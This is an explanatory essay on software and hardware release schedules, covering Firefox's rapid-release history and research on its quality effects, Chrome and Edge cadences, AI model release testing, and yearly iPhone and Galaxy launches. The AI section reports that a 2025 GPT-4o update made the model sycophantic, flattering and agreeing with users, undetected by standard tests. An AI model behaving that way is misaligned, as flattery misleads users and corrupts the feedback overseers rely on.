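Before 2011, a new whole number meant a big change to Firefox. Khomh and colleagues counted about 16 percent more lines of code in version 4 than in version 3.6. Each of the next five versions differed in length from the one before by about 1 percent or less, although a line count misses code that developers rewrote without making it longer. Most users would have struggled to explain how Firefox 6 differed from Firefox 4, according to Digital Trends' *Mozilla stands behind Firefox's rapid release schedule*.

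Users had also been getting smaller updates all along. Khomh and colleagues put the average gap between minor versions under the old system at four weeks. They list 12 updates of any kind in the nine months after Firefox 4, or one about every 23 days. So for people who kept their browser up to date, updates became only slightly more frequent, even though major versions came out ten times as often.

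Critics suspected that Mozilla was raising Firefox's version numbers to catch up with its rivals. TechPowerUp wrote that Mozilla was "obviously inflating version numbers" to position the browser better against Chrome, Internet Explorer and Opera.

Mozilla gave a technical reason for using whole numbers for new versions of Firefox. Software makers conventionally use a minor number for an update that won't break anything that worked with the previous version. In a review of 2011, Mozilla's Robert Nyman wrote that some new versions of Firefox had included incompatible changes to the interfaces that other software relies on, and that Mozilla used a whole number to warn people about this. On the Linux news site LWN, kripkenstein (2011), in *Thunderbird too*, wrote that Firefox and Chrome updates really did break things, and that it also made sense for Firefox to use a numbering scheme already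 familiar from Chrome. Another reader objected that Chrome updates almost never broke extensions, Chrome's equivalent of add-ons. kripkenstein agreed that Chrome's extension system was less fragile, but replied that an update to either browser could still break websites.

The compatibility argument justifies a new whole number for a version that breaks something, but it doesn't fully explain why Mozilla used one for every version. The 2011 roadmap assigned the numbers 5, 6 and 7 when much of their content was still "anything" that would be ready, so nobody could have known which of them would cause problems. Catching up with Chrome doesn't fully explain it either, because if both browsers add one every six weeks, the difference between their version numbers stays the same.

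Firefox eventually passed Chrome in version number, reaching 155 a week before Chrome reached 153. But Google had asked users in 2010 not to "read too much into the pace of version number changes", which showed only that it was moving through release cycles.

### Businesses and add-on makers

Large organisations had a more serious problem than the numbering. Mozilla had previously supported several versions of Firefox in parallel, but under the new system each version replaced the last. Mozilla ended support for Firefox 4 when Firefox 5 came out three months later, according to ITPro's *Mozilla says enterprise is not a big focus*. Organisations that wanted the latest security fixes now had to accept new features with them and retest their own software.

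eWeek's *Mozilla's Firefox Enterprise Policy* (2011) quoted a blog comment by John Walicki of IBM, who had 500,000 corporate users on Firefox 3.6. He wrote that he could deploy Firefox 4 with security holes that Mozilla might never fix, start testing thousands of internal applications again for Firefox 5, or stay on 3.6. An organisation that needs more than six weeks to test its applications cannot finish before the next version arrives. Mike Kaply, the consultant whose blog Walicki was commenting on, called rapid release "an absolute fail for large deployments".

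Asa Dotzler, a community coordinator at Mozilla, replied that business customers had never been a focus and shouldn't be. Microsoft promptly invited Walicki to consider returning to Internet Explorer. InternetNews' *Enterprises Should Embrace Firefox* (2011) argued that businesses were objecting to "a simple number change". But Firefox 5 contained more than 1,000 improvements, and Walicki would have had to test them even if Mozilla had called the release 4.0.2.

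Mozilla's chair, Mitchell Baker, acknowledged the difficulties in August 2011 but defended the schedule. Under the old one, finished features had sometimes waited nearly a year for release. At a meeting with businesses that month, Mozilla presented the fixed dates as an advantage and pointed out that businesses could test each version during its 12 weeks in Aurora and Beta, according to its notes in *Enterprise/Meetings/2011 Aug* (2011). That gave them more time to prepare, but they would still have had to test a new version every six weeks.

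Mozilla (2012) solved this in January with the Extended Support Release (ESR), a version for organisations that changes about once a year and receives only security updates in between. Cunningham (2012) reported in *Mozilla Announces Firefox Extended Support Release* that the first was based on Firefox 10 and that Mozilla planned to support each one for nine six-week release cycles, or 54 weeks. Mozilla has since changed its main schedule twice, and a year now covers about 26 regular versions instead of nine. The ESR has stayed at roughly one new version a year, so businesses that use it get a new browser about as often as Apple or Samsung releases a new flagship phone.

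When Google moved Chrome to a four-week release cycle, it also offered a slower channel for businesses. Mineer (2021), in *Speeding up Chrome's release cycle*, announced this channel, called Extended Stable, with a new version every eight weeks. According to Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, Google made it by taking every second regular version and adding important security fixes for another four weeks. Extended Stable doesn't receive every security fix that goes into the regular channel.

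Add-on developers couldn't avoid the faster releases this way, because most of their users were on the regular version. In *Why do Firefox updates break add-ons?* (2011), a Firefox developer who had given up maintaining his own add-ons wrote that he understood why others worried about the pace. Updates that could break add-ons had come about once a year and would now come more than eight times a year. He added that Mozilla wasn't making more changes in total, only releasing them sooner and in smaller pieces.

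Mozilla's own rules caused part of the trouble. Firefox had treated add-ons as incompatible with a new version by default, so a higher version number could disable an add-on that would have worked. In *Add-on compatibility & rapid releases proposal*, Scott (2011) suggested that Mozilla instead assume that add-ons on its site worked until it detected a fault. From Firefox 10, the browser itself enabled add-ons that their makers had marked as compatible with Firefox 4 or later.

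By September 2011, Mozilla had reported that 97 percent of the add-ons that worked with Firefox 5 also worked with Firefox 6, and it expected 99 percent for the step to Firefox 7 (both figures quoted in Geeky Gadgets, 2011). Even a small failure rate could annoy a lot of users when updates came every six weeks, because many people use several add-ons. If each add-on has a 3 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, someone with 14 add-ons has about a 35 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁴) of losing at least one in a single update. At a 1 percent failure rate, the chance is about 13 percent.

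### From six weeks to two

Firefox moved to a four-week release cycle before Chrome did. Mozilla said in *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) that it was making the change because it had received many requests to bring features to market sooner and its teams were already working in shorter cycles. It planned to shorten the cycle from seven weeks to six, five and then four, watching for build failures and new bugs along the way. When a reader predicted shoddy work, Ritu Kothari, who led Firefox's release management, replied that developers had as much time as before to finish a change and more dates on which to release it.

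Chrome moved to a four-week cycle in 2021, more than a year after Firefox. Mineer attributed the change to better testing and release processes, and ITPro's *Google speeds up Chrome update cycle to four weeks* noted that it brought Chrome into line with Firefox. Google's later *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) says Chrome has long led the industry in release speed. That is fair for 2010, but Firefox adopted the four-week cycle first.

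In March 2026, Google announced that Chrome would release a new version every two weeks, starting with version 153. The schedule in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) shows how the overlap between versions makes this possible. Google starts to stabilise a version when it splits a copy, or branch, from the main code. Chrome 153 would have reached users 29 days after branching under the old schedule, and took 22 under the new one. The interval between releases halved, but the time for stabilisation fell by only about a quarter. Google branched Chrome 154 on 31 August, eight days before Chrome 153 came out.

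Google's reasons for the two-week cycle include security as well as faster features. Chromium's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before users receive it. AI bug-finding tools and community reports have increased the number of fixes, and a shorter cycle makes them easier to manage. Even before the two-week cycle, users could get a fix within days, because Chrome had issued weekly security updates since 2023.

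Both of Chrome's main rivals in the table above adopted the same interval, and both scheduled it to start before Google did. Microsoft's *Faster updates, enterprise-friendly schedule* (2026) announced in June that Edge would move to two weeks from version 152, with about half as much new content in each release. Edge's Extended Stable version stays at eight weeks. Thurrott's *Microsoft Edge is Moving to a 2-Week Release Cycle in August* interprets the move as following Google's lead. Competition may have played only a small part, though, because Edge shares its Chromium code with Chrome and would have had to skip every other version of that code if it had stayed at four weeks. Brave, another Chromium browser, is also adopting the two-week cycle, according to Google.

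Firefox has its own codebase, so its move is better evidence of a response to Chrome. Mozilla announced the change in early July, four months after Google, and chose the same interval and almost the same starting date. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) suggested that a faster schedule might help Firefox look competitive. But Mozilla also had a practical reason. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) had announced in May that Mozilla would schedule up to three smaller "dot" releases between major versions, because finished fixes were waiting for weeks and unplanned releases were common. Firefox 152 then had six dot releases, which makes seven updates in about four weeks, counting the major version.

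Mozilla expects fewer dot releases under the two-week cycle, so the total number of updates could fall even as the number of versions doubles. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) stresses that Firefox won't ship twice as many features. The change puts more strain on the volunteers who help users, and Mozilla has warned contributors about burnout. Support questions typically rise by 30 percent in the first ten days after a release. If that pattern holds, 10 of every 14 days will be busy, instead of 10 of every 28.

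Mozilla calls Firefox's new two-week release schedule an experiment and says it may change it, but has kept to it so far. *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September* (Brinkmann, 2026) quotes the original notice to developers. Six 14-day intervals after Firefox 155 would put the release of Firefox 161 on 24 November, and Brinkmann's site covered that version on 25 November.

Unlike Google and Mozilla, Apple releases a major version of its browser only once a year, alongside its operating systems. Safari 27 is part of macOS 27 and iOS 27 (*Safari 27 Announced* (2026)). Smaller updates are also tied to the operating systems. In November 2026, Apple was testing Safari 27.3 alongside version 27.3 of those systems, according to Releasebot's *Safari Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In 2025, Apple skipped from Safari 18 to 26 to match the numbers of its operating systems, as WebKit's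 *News from WWDC25* (2025) explained, but it still released only one major version that year. The first beta of Safari 27 had 58 new features and 525 fixes, many of which Google or Mozilla would have spread over a year of smaller releases.

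## Did faster releases make Firefox worse?

Faster releases did not make Firefox clearly worse, but they had drawbacks. After Mozilla cut the interval between versions from about a year to six weeks in 2011, people reported new crash-causing bugs at about the same daily rate, and the number of crashes per day stayed within its earlier range. But crashes happened sooner after users started the browser, Mozilla fixed a smaller share of the bugs, and its testers ran far fewer kinds of test on each version.

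Firefox's switch to faster releases is a natural before-and-after test because the same organisation kept making the same product, with most of the same staff. Comparisons between two products are harder to interpret. Baysal and colleagues (2011), cited by Khomh and colleagues, found that Firefox's developers, then still on the slow schedule, fixed bugs a median of 16 days sooner than Chrome's. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two browsers differed in much more than their schedules, so the result doesn't show that slow releases help.

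### Bugs and crashes

Khomh and colleagues compared versions of Firefox released in 2010 and 2011, using data from a crash reporter built into every version. When Firefox crashes, the reporter sends Mozilla the version number, technical details of the fault and how long the browser had been running. Mozilla groups similar crashes, and its testers file bug reports for the most common groups. The researchers could therefore count crashes without relying on users to write in. But they counted only bugs linked to crashes, so a menu that opened the wrong page would not appear in their figures.

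The table shows the main results. Some details come from a longer version of the study, *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the schedule had no effect.

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bugs reported per day after release | similar | similar | 0.3 |
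| Crashes per day | about 10,000 to 200,000 | about 50,000 or 125,000 | 0.73 |
| Median running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.000006 |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days | 0.00000005 |

The first row is a daily rate because a version that stays in use for a year collects more bug reports than an equally good one that Mozilla replaces after six weeks. Khomh and colleagues therefore divided each version's bug count by the number of days until the next release. Suppose an old version collects 300 reports in 300 days and a new one collects 42 in 42 days. The new version looks about seven times better on the raw count, but both collect one report a day.

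This adjustment could make rapid releases look worse than they were. If most reports arrive soon after a release, a version that lasts six weeks will have a higher daily rate than an equally good one that lasts a year. But when the same type of crash occurred in several versions, the researchers assigned its bug to the oldest one, which favours rapid releases. For example, a fault that survived from Firefox 4 into Firefox 5 counted only against Firefox 4.

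The sample was also small and uneven, with 25 versions from before the switch and 11 from after it. Of the 25, 23 were minor updates, mostly to Firefox 3.6. With so few versions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so a high p-value doesn't prove that the schedules were equally good. But minor updates are a demanding standard because they contain few new features that could go wrong, and it is to Mozilla's credit that its six-weekly versions produced bugs at a similar rate.

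The clearest sign of lower quality is that sessions ending in a crash lasted about six minutes instead of eleven. Khomh and colleagues could not explain this drop in their first study. For the longer version, they sent their results to six Mozilla employees, two of whom replied. One pointed out that the drop came around the time of Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, and thought that large changes in that version were the likely cause. The other suspected the new way of working. Mozilla now had about 30 experimental copies of the code in development at once, and merging them could create faults that none of them had alone. If the first employee is right, the shorter time between releases had little to do with the drop.

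### Did users get fixes sooner?

The median fixing time fell from 16 days to 6, but Mozilla also fixed a smaller share of the reported bugs. It fixed at least half of them in almost every version on the old schedule, and less than half in every version on the new one. The median covers only bugs that developers fixed, so the shorter time may overstate the improvement.

Suppose five bugs take 2, 6, 16, 40 and 90 days to fix. The median is 16 days. If developers postpone the two hardest ones, the remaining times are 2, 6 and 16 days, and the median falls to 6 although nobody has worked faster. One of the Mozilla engineers described something similar, saying that easy and hard bugs all counted towards one long release cycle under the old schedule, but now the hard ones moved to later versions. Also, when the first study appeared in 2012, the newest bugs were only a few months old, so its data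 could not include any of them that would take a year to fix.

Developers may also have had too many reports to deal with. During testing, the average number of new bug reports per day rose from 2.6 to 10.7. The median barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.8, which suggests that a few versions received most of the extra reports.

A fix helps users only once it reaches them. Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues studied 72,114 Firefox bugs and feature requests in *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, about half from the old release schedule and half from the new, faster one. Developers assigned and completed the work in a median of 11 days under the new schedule, down from 19. Surprisingly, finished work then waited a median of 104 days for release, up from 54.

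Minor updates explain much of this. Under the old schedule, work that went into minor updates between major versions waited a median of only 25 days. The median interval between releases of any size was 40 days under the old schedule and 42 under the new one. Work that had to wait for a major version did reach users sooner after the switch.

The rest of the explanation is the time each version spent in testing. A change took 12 to 18 weeks to get through Mozilla's release train, and the midpoint of 15 weeks, or 105 days, almost exactly matches the median wait. Most of that wait was the 12 weeks on the Aurora and Beta test channels, and the six-week interval between releases added only three weeks on average. If Mozilla had moved to two-week releases but kept 12 weeks of testing, the average wait would have fallen by only 13 percent, to 13 weeks.

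The new schedule did make the wait more predictable, as the typical deviation from the median fell from 64 days to 17. Da Costa and colleagues surveyed 37 developers from Firefox and two other projects, who most often cited faster delivery as the reason for adopting rapid releases. Of the 14 Firefox developers who commented on the longer wait, six said it matched their experience and five disagreed. One who agreed thought developers now spent longer polishing their work because missing a release no longer mattered much.

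Users also installed new versions sooner. Khomh and colleagues estimated this from the share of crash reports that came from each version. The previous version's share took nine weeks to fall to half after Firefox 4 was released, but only four weeks after Firefox 7 was. This matters for security because old versions may lack important fixes. Almost 20 percent of users, many of them in companies, stayed on an old version for much longer. The longer study dropped the question because browsers had begun to update automatically.

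### Narrower but more frequent testing

Mozilla had to decide what to test in the shorter time available. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 test runs from June 2006 to June 2012, covering Firefox 2 to 13. The runs used 1,547 test cases, about 90 percent of them manual. In a typical test case, the tester visits two websites, clicks Back twice and Forward twice, and checks that the right pages load.

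Testing became more intense but covered less. The median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, while the number of different test cases fell from almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 to 270 for Firefox 5 and 100 for Firefox 12. A Mozilla test engineer told the researchers that his team had "had to cut the fat" and concentrate on areas likely to fail. He saw this narrow focus as a strength because the team could examine those areas in depth.

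Mäntylä and colleagues found no significant change in the number of different test cases per day, but dividing by time makes less sense for tests than for bug counts. If nobody tests a feature before a release, a fault in it can reach users no matter how many other tests Mozilla ran that day. A better argument for the narrower tests is that each version contained fewer changes, so less of the browser was likely to have broken.

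Some of the fall also came from automation. The engineer said that when Mozilla switched schedules, it automated all of its basic weekly tests and many of the more complex ones. Tests of Firefox in other languages also moved to automated systems, so they no longer appeared in the database.

However, automation can't fully replace a large and varied group of people, and the number of testers fell even more sharply than the number of test cases. About 1,900 people tested Firefox 4 and its updates. Firefox 10, the first Extended Support Release and the most heavily tested version on the new schedule, had 34 testers. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to keep up. According to the engineer, the smaller community often meant that Mozilla heard about problems only after release, which in effect turned the first users of each version into testers.

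The Nightly and Beta channels provided a second safeguard. An engineer interviewed for the longer Khomh study put Nightly's audience at 25,000, about a quarter of what Mozilla had hoped for, and Beta's at 1.2 million, about an eighth. He still thought that rapid releases would have been impossible without these channels, and advised small projects to consider whether they could get enough testing in a short cycle.

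Mäntylä and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of short intervals from that of other changes. Once they controlled for the date and the length of the interval, the switch to a release train no longer had a significant effect on the number of test runs per day. Short intervals had a significant effect, including those between minor updates under the old schedule. As one explanation, they suggest that every release, however small, needs a fixed set of tests to check that old features still work.

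The cost of this is easy to work out. If every release needs F fixed tests, a firm makes n releases a year, and the year's new features need V tests between them, then the total is

nF + V

The Mozilla engineer guessed very roughly that about 20 of every 100 tests were fixed, meaning they were repeated for every release, and the other 80 covered new features. At nine releases a year, that gives 180 fixed tests and 720 for new features, a total of 900. Moving to 26 releases with the same yearly features would raise the total to 1,240, or 38 percent more. Frequent releases are therefore manageable if most tests cover new features, but they add much more work if most tests are fixed.

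### Patches that skip stages

Some urgent patches can't wait to pass through every release channel, so developers "uplift" them directly to a later one. Each skipped channel cuts testing time by six weeks. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined 7,267 uplift requests from September 2014 to August 2016. Of these, 4,368 were for Aurora, 2,614 for Beta and 285 for the version already in public use.

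About 8 percent of the uplifted patches introduced a new fault. The rate was 8.8 percent on Aurora, 8.3 on Beta and 7.9 on the public version. Mozilla's managers applied stricter rules the closer a patch was to the public, so the patches were not equally risky to begin with. The lower rate on the public version therefore doesn't show that skipping more stages did no harm. Castelluccio and colleagues also give no rate for ordinary patches, so their figures can't show whether skipping stages made faults more likely.

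Among patches uplifted to Aurora, those that caused faults had a median length of 155 lines, compared with 34 for those that didn't, and the gap was similar on the other channels. Patches by experienced developers caused faults more often on Aurora and Beta, probably because those developers got the hardest problems. The release managers were surprised that fixes for crashes and security holes often caused new faults, and suggested that urgency might have lowered the quality of those fixes. If so, the risk comes from rushing individual changes, which can happen on any release schedule.

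### Other explanations

When Mozilla moved to faster releases in 2011, it also began projects to reduce Firefox's memory use, make it feel faster and prevent crashes. The first Khomh study treated the staff as largely constant, but the longer version found that the average number of active developers per month had risen from 145 to 227. Much of this growth had begun before the switch. More developers could mean more fixes, but also more people unfamiliar with the code, so it's unclear which way this biases the results.

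Comparing versions from the same period avoids many of these problems. *Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared regular versions of Firefox with the slower Extended Support Releases, which share much of their code. The regular versions did not have higher rates of reported security holes. The researchers argue that attackers need time to learn how to exploit new code, so frequent changes can offer some protection.

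All of these studies concern Firefox. *Releasing Fast and Slow* (Kula, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) studied the bank ING and found that rapid releases could improve code review and the quality that users perceived. Rapid releases were late more often than slower ones, but by less time. These findings fit the Firefox evidence reasonably well. However, teams with simpler products or better automation may find it easier to release rapidly, which could explain some of the apparent benefit.

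### Do the findings apply to AI models?

The findings about scheduling probably carry over to AI. Dividing a year's improvements into more releases doesn't by itself create more faults, and a lab that releases models often may still spend a long time on each one. The findings about quality are harder to apply, because Mozilla learned about crashes automatically and could quickly replace a bad version, while AI labs can do these things only partly.

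Labs can also replace a bad model if they run it on their own servers. Switching users back to the previous model is far easier than recalling hardware, as Samsung had to do with the Galaxy Note 7 and Intel with a Pentium III processor. But a lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

The larger difference is that software can detect a crash automatically, while a false or harmful answer can look like any other answer in a lab's logs. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company reported that May that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers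 had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Counting crashes would not have revealed the fault, and the user ratings were misleading.

Gradual release is therefore less useful for a model than for a browser, unless people use it to look for the right faults. It can also be much shorter. Each Firefox version spent 12 weeks with test users in 2011, while OpenAI began to extend GPT-6 Astra to Business and Pro subscribers a day after the first customers received it. These periods aren't fully comparable, because labs do much of their testing before any customer has access, but a day gives outside users little time to find subtle problems.

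Mozilla's solution of testing fewer features per release also suits AI safety tests poorly. It worked for Firefox because a change to the video player was unlikely to break bookmarks. In an AI model, the same weights produce answers on every subject, so training to improve coding could also change how the model responds to requests for help with a weapon. A lab therefore has reason to repeat all its safety tests even for a point release. If 80 of every 100 tests must be run for each release regardless of how much changed, going from 9 releases a year to 26 raises the total from 900 tests to 2,260, an increase of about 150 percent. If only 20 must be run each time, the increase is about 38 percent.

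To test more frequent releases, a lab can hire more testers, automate tests or spend less time on each model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models for risks, down from several months. OpenAI attributed the shorter time to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation helped Mozilla too, but it works best for faults that someone already knows to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

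## Why do smartphones come out once a year?

Smartphones come out once a year because phone makers aim for the same season every year, and their suppliers, factories, mobile carriers and software teams plan around it. A new phone usually takes more than a year to develop, so makers work on several at once. The median interval between Apple's main iPhone releases since 2007 is 364 days, although owners now keep their phones longer than they did ten years ago.

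### iPhone and Galaxy release dates

The table shows the first day Apple sold any of each year's main iPhones. It leaves out the cheaper SE and "e" models.

| Year | First model on sale | Date | Interval in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | iPhone | 29 June | – |
| 2008 | 3G | 11 July | 378 |
| 2009 | 3GS | 19 June | 343 |
| 2010 | 4 | 24 June | 370 |
| 2011 | 4s | 14 October | 477 |
| 2012 | 5 | 21 September | 343 |
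| 2013 | 5s | 20 September | 364 |
| 2014 | 6 | 19 September | 364 |
| 2015 | 6s | 25 September | 371 |
| 2016 | 7 | 16 September | 357 |
| 2017 | 8 | 22 September | 371 |
| 2018 | XS | 21 September | 364 |
| 2019 | 11 | 20 September | 364 |
| 2020 | 12 | 23 October | 399 |
| 2021 | 13 | 24 September | 336 |
| 2022 | 14 | 16 September | 357 |
| 2023 | 15 | 22 September | 371 |
| 2024 | 16 | 20 September | 364 |
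| 2025 | 17 | 19 September | 364 |
| 2026 | 18 Pro | 18 September | 364 |

Apple launched its first four iPhones in June or July. It moved to the autumn with the iPhone 4s in 2011, and that move produced the longest interval between launches, 477 days. The next longest ended in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted production and the iPhone 12 came out in late October. Twelve of the 14 intervals since the iPhone 5 lasted 51, 52 or 53 weeks, and the other two were those just before and after the iPhone 12.

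A short interval followed both of the late launches. After launching five weeks late in 2020, Apple returned to September with its next phone only 336 days later. If development time set the date, the delay would probably have pushed that phone back as well. This is time pacing tied to the calendar rather than to the date of the previous launch.

The record looks less regular if one counts only the best model each year. In 2017, Apple's best phone was the iPhone X, which went on sale six weeks after the iPhone 8. Counting the X instead of the 8 lengthens the interval before it from 371 days to 413 and shortens the interval after it from 364 days to 322.

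Samsung's Galaxy S phones also come out about once a year, but less regularly. From the S7 in March 2016 to the S25 in February 2025, the nine gaps between launches averaged 362 days and ranged from 329 to 406. The launches fell between late January and late April.

### What holds the interval near a year

Much of the cost of a new phone comes before the first sale. *Here's Why Apple Is Waiting Until 2027 To Release The iPhone 18* (Mogg, 2026) notes that each model needs its own components, manufacturing capacity, supply-chain planning and marketing. Suppose a maker spends $1 billion to design each model and equip the factories, and sells 50 million phones a year. Those costs come to $20 per phone if it releases one model a year, and $40 if it releases two and total sales don't rise.

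Each new design also carries a risk of production problems. In 2015, Samsung had trouble making the curved screens and metal casings of the Galaxy S6 edge. Critics liked the phone, but Samsung couldn't make enough, according to *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (Toh, 2016). A maker that replaced its phones every six months would face that risk twice as often.

Mobile networks need time to test a phone before they sell it. According to Lee and Lee's *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone*, an executive at one network said his team began testing Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 in May 2016 and had the usual amount of time. The phone went on sale in August, so testing took about three months. Testing for that long makes a new phone every few weeks impractical, but it would still allow one every six months.

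The holiday season gives Apple a reason to launch in the autumn. In its financial year to September 2025, Apple earned about a third of its iPhone revenue between October and December, which is only a quarter of the year. Some of that peak comes from the launch itself, because many people buy a new phone as soon as it comes out. Holiday sales also can't explain why Samsung releases a new Galaxy S every year, because it launches the phone just after the holidays.

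Payment plans fit a yearly cycle too. In the United States, Apple (2026) offers the iPhone 18 Pro for 24 monthly payments or on a lease of 12 or 24 months. A customer who starts a plan at one September launch therefore finishes at another. But the same plans would work just as well with launches every six months, so they probably reinforce the yearly interval rather than cause it.

Apple schedules each yearly version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to come out around the same time as new iPhones. It released iOS 27 four days before the iPhone 18 Pro. But a new phone doesn't always need a new yearly version. Apple launched the iPhone 17e in March 2026 with iOS 26.3, a minor version, and Samsung launched the Galaxy S7 and the Note 7 five months apart, both with Android 6.0.1.

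None of these constraints alone requires a gap of exactly twelve months, but a maker that wants to launch in the same season every time has to wait a whole number of years between launches. If Apple switched to nine-month intervals after a September launch, its next three launches would fall in June, March and December. Suppliers, networks and Apple's own software teams would have to change their plans each time.

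### Several phones in development at once

Lee and Lee trace the Samsung Note 7 to discussions about features more than a year before its recall in September 2016. The previous model, the Note 5, went on sale in August 2015, so Samsung was already planning the next phone when it was launching the Note 5 or had just begun selling it.

Apple's plans extend at least as far ahead. In November 2025, two months after the iPhone 17 came out, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman described the phones that Apple intended to release in autumn 2026 and spring 2027. Apple also had the iPhone 17e due in March 2026. It was therefore preparing for at least three launches at once, although its plans don't show how far the engineering had progressed.

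Phone projects overlap the way Firefox versions do. If a phone takes 24 months to develop and a new one comes out every 12, two are in development at any time. To release one every six months, a maker would need four projects at once and enough engineers and factories to support them.

The overlap also limits how a phone maker can respond to a rival. The company can change a price, move a launch by a few weeks or drop a feature that isn't ready. A phone designed in response to this September's iPhone would be unlikely to reach shops before the next iPhone does.

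### How long owners keep their phones

Americans keep a smartphone for 29 months on average, up from about 22 months in 2016, according to a Reviews.org survey that CNBC reported in November 2025. If purchases are spread evenly over time, about 41 percent of owners now buy a new phone each year, down from about 55 percent in 2016.

Owners can wait longer partly because older phones keep receiving updates. Apple released software updates for the original iPhone for two years and seven months, and for the 2018 iPhone XS for more than eight years. Longer payment plans may also be a reason. AT&T and Verizon extended theirs to 36 months in 2021 and 2022.

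Apple and Samsung kept launching phones every year even as people replaced theirs less often, so the release interval doesn't show how often a typical customer wants a new phone. A yearly launch makes sense even if nobody buys two in a row, because a different group of owners is ready to replace their phones each year. If Apple launched only every second year, half of these groups would have to choose between a year-old design and a rival's new one.

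Because people keep their phones longer, the typical buyer also sees a larger improvement than the maker advertises. Apple says the graphics processor in the iPhone 18 Pro is up to 40 percent faster than the one in the 17 Pro, but someone who has waited 29 months to upgrade gets two or three years of improvements at once.

### Apple's split launches

Apple has split the launch of the iPhone 18 range, but it hasn't confirmed when the rest will arrive. On 9 September 2026, it announced the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September. It also announced its first foldable phone, the iPhone Duo, for sale from 23 October (Apple, 2026). Thurrott's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Are Coming on September 18* called the lack of a standard iPhone 18 a significant change to the release cycle.

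The spring half of the split is still known only from reports. MacRumors' *Apple Skipping iPhone 18 This Year* (2026) cited supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo and others, who expected the iPhone 18, the cheaper 18e and a second iPhone Air around March 2027. These sources were right that Apple would not release the iPhone 18 in 2026, which makes their spring date more credible.

Apple had already split two generations between two years. The iPhone 16e came out in February 2025 and the 17e in March 2026, five or six months after the rest of their generations. Mogg overlooks both in writing that Apple had never split a generation this way. Moving the standard model to the spring is new for Apple.

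Mogg summarises Gurman's reasons for the change. It would steady Apple's revenue, put less strain on its manufacturers and stop its premium and budget phones from competing for attention. It would also give Apple more time to respond to rivals' launches. Competition may therefore have influenced how Apple arranges its releases, but it hasn't shortened the interval for any model.

The interval between standard iPhones will lengthen to about 18 months if the iPhone 18 follows the iPhone 17 in March 2027. The Pro interval stayed at 364 days, and the 17e came 376 days after the 16e.

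Launch counts will nevertheless rise. Apple released five new iPhones in 2025 and four in 2026. If three come out in spring 2027 and Apple replaces its three latest autumn models on schedule, the total for 2027 will be six, or 50 percent more than in 2026. Every model would still be on a cycle of about a year or longer, so the higher count would not mean that Apple had sped up.

### The Galaxy Note 7

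Samsung tried to get ahead of Apple in 2016 and ended up recalling its new phone. It put the Galaxy Note 7 on sale on 19 August, four weeks before the iPhone 7. Lee and Lee, who relied largely on unnamed sources, report that Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would have few striking new features, so they brought the launch forward and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung said it chose launch dates according to whether a product was ready.

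Until then, earlier launches had worked well for Samsung. Since 2015, it had moved its Galaxy S and Note launches forward by about a month, which helped it earn its best quarterly profit in more than two years, according to Toh.

Owners began reporting battery fires within days of the Note 7's release. On 2 September, Samsung announced that it would replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped. It switched from batteries made by its affiliate Samsung SDI to ones from Amperex Technology, but some of the replacement phones caught fire too. Samsung ended production on 11 October.

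The final US recall of Samsung's Galaxy Note7 covered about 1.9 million phones. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. The agency's notice a month earlier, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016), listed 26 reports of burns and 55 of property damage, so Samsung or the agency must have revised the earlier figures. Samsung could use software updates to limit charging and eventually disable the phones, but it could not repair a battery remotely.

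Samsung (2017) presented its findings on the Note 7 fires in January with three outside firms that had run their own investigations. Claims Journal's *Samsung Probe Shows Battery Design, Assembly Behind Note 7 Fires* (2017) reports that the work involved about 700 people, 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and gives an estimated recall cost of more than $6 billion.

Exponent, one of the outside firms, found different faults in the two makers' batteries (White, 2017, *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*). The first maker's battery pouch was too small, which damaged the negative electrode in one corner and could cause a short circuit. In the second maker's batteries, poor welding had left sharp bumps on a metal tab, and these could press through to the opposite electrode as the battery swelled and shrank with use. Some of these batteries also lacked a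 protective strip of tape.

The evidence that haste caused the first fault is weak. Samsung unveiled the Note 7 ten days earlier in the year than the Note 5, but US sales began only two days earlier, 364 days after the Note 5 went on sale. The schedule had changed more in 2015, when the Note 5 followed the Note 4 after just 308 days, without a similar wave of fires. An analyst told Toh that firms often shorten testing to release a phone sooner, but he said only that Samsung might have done so.

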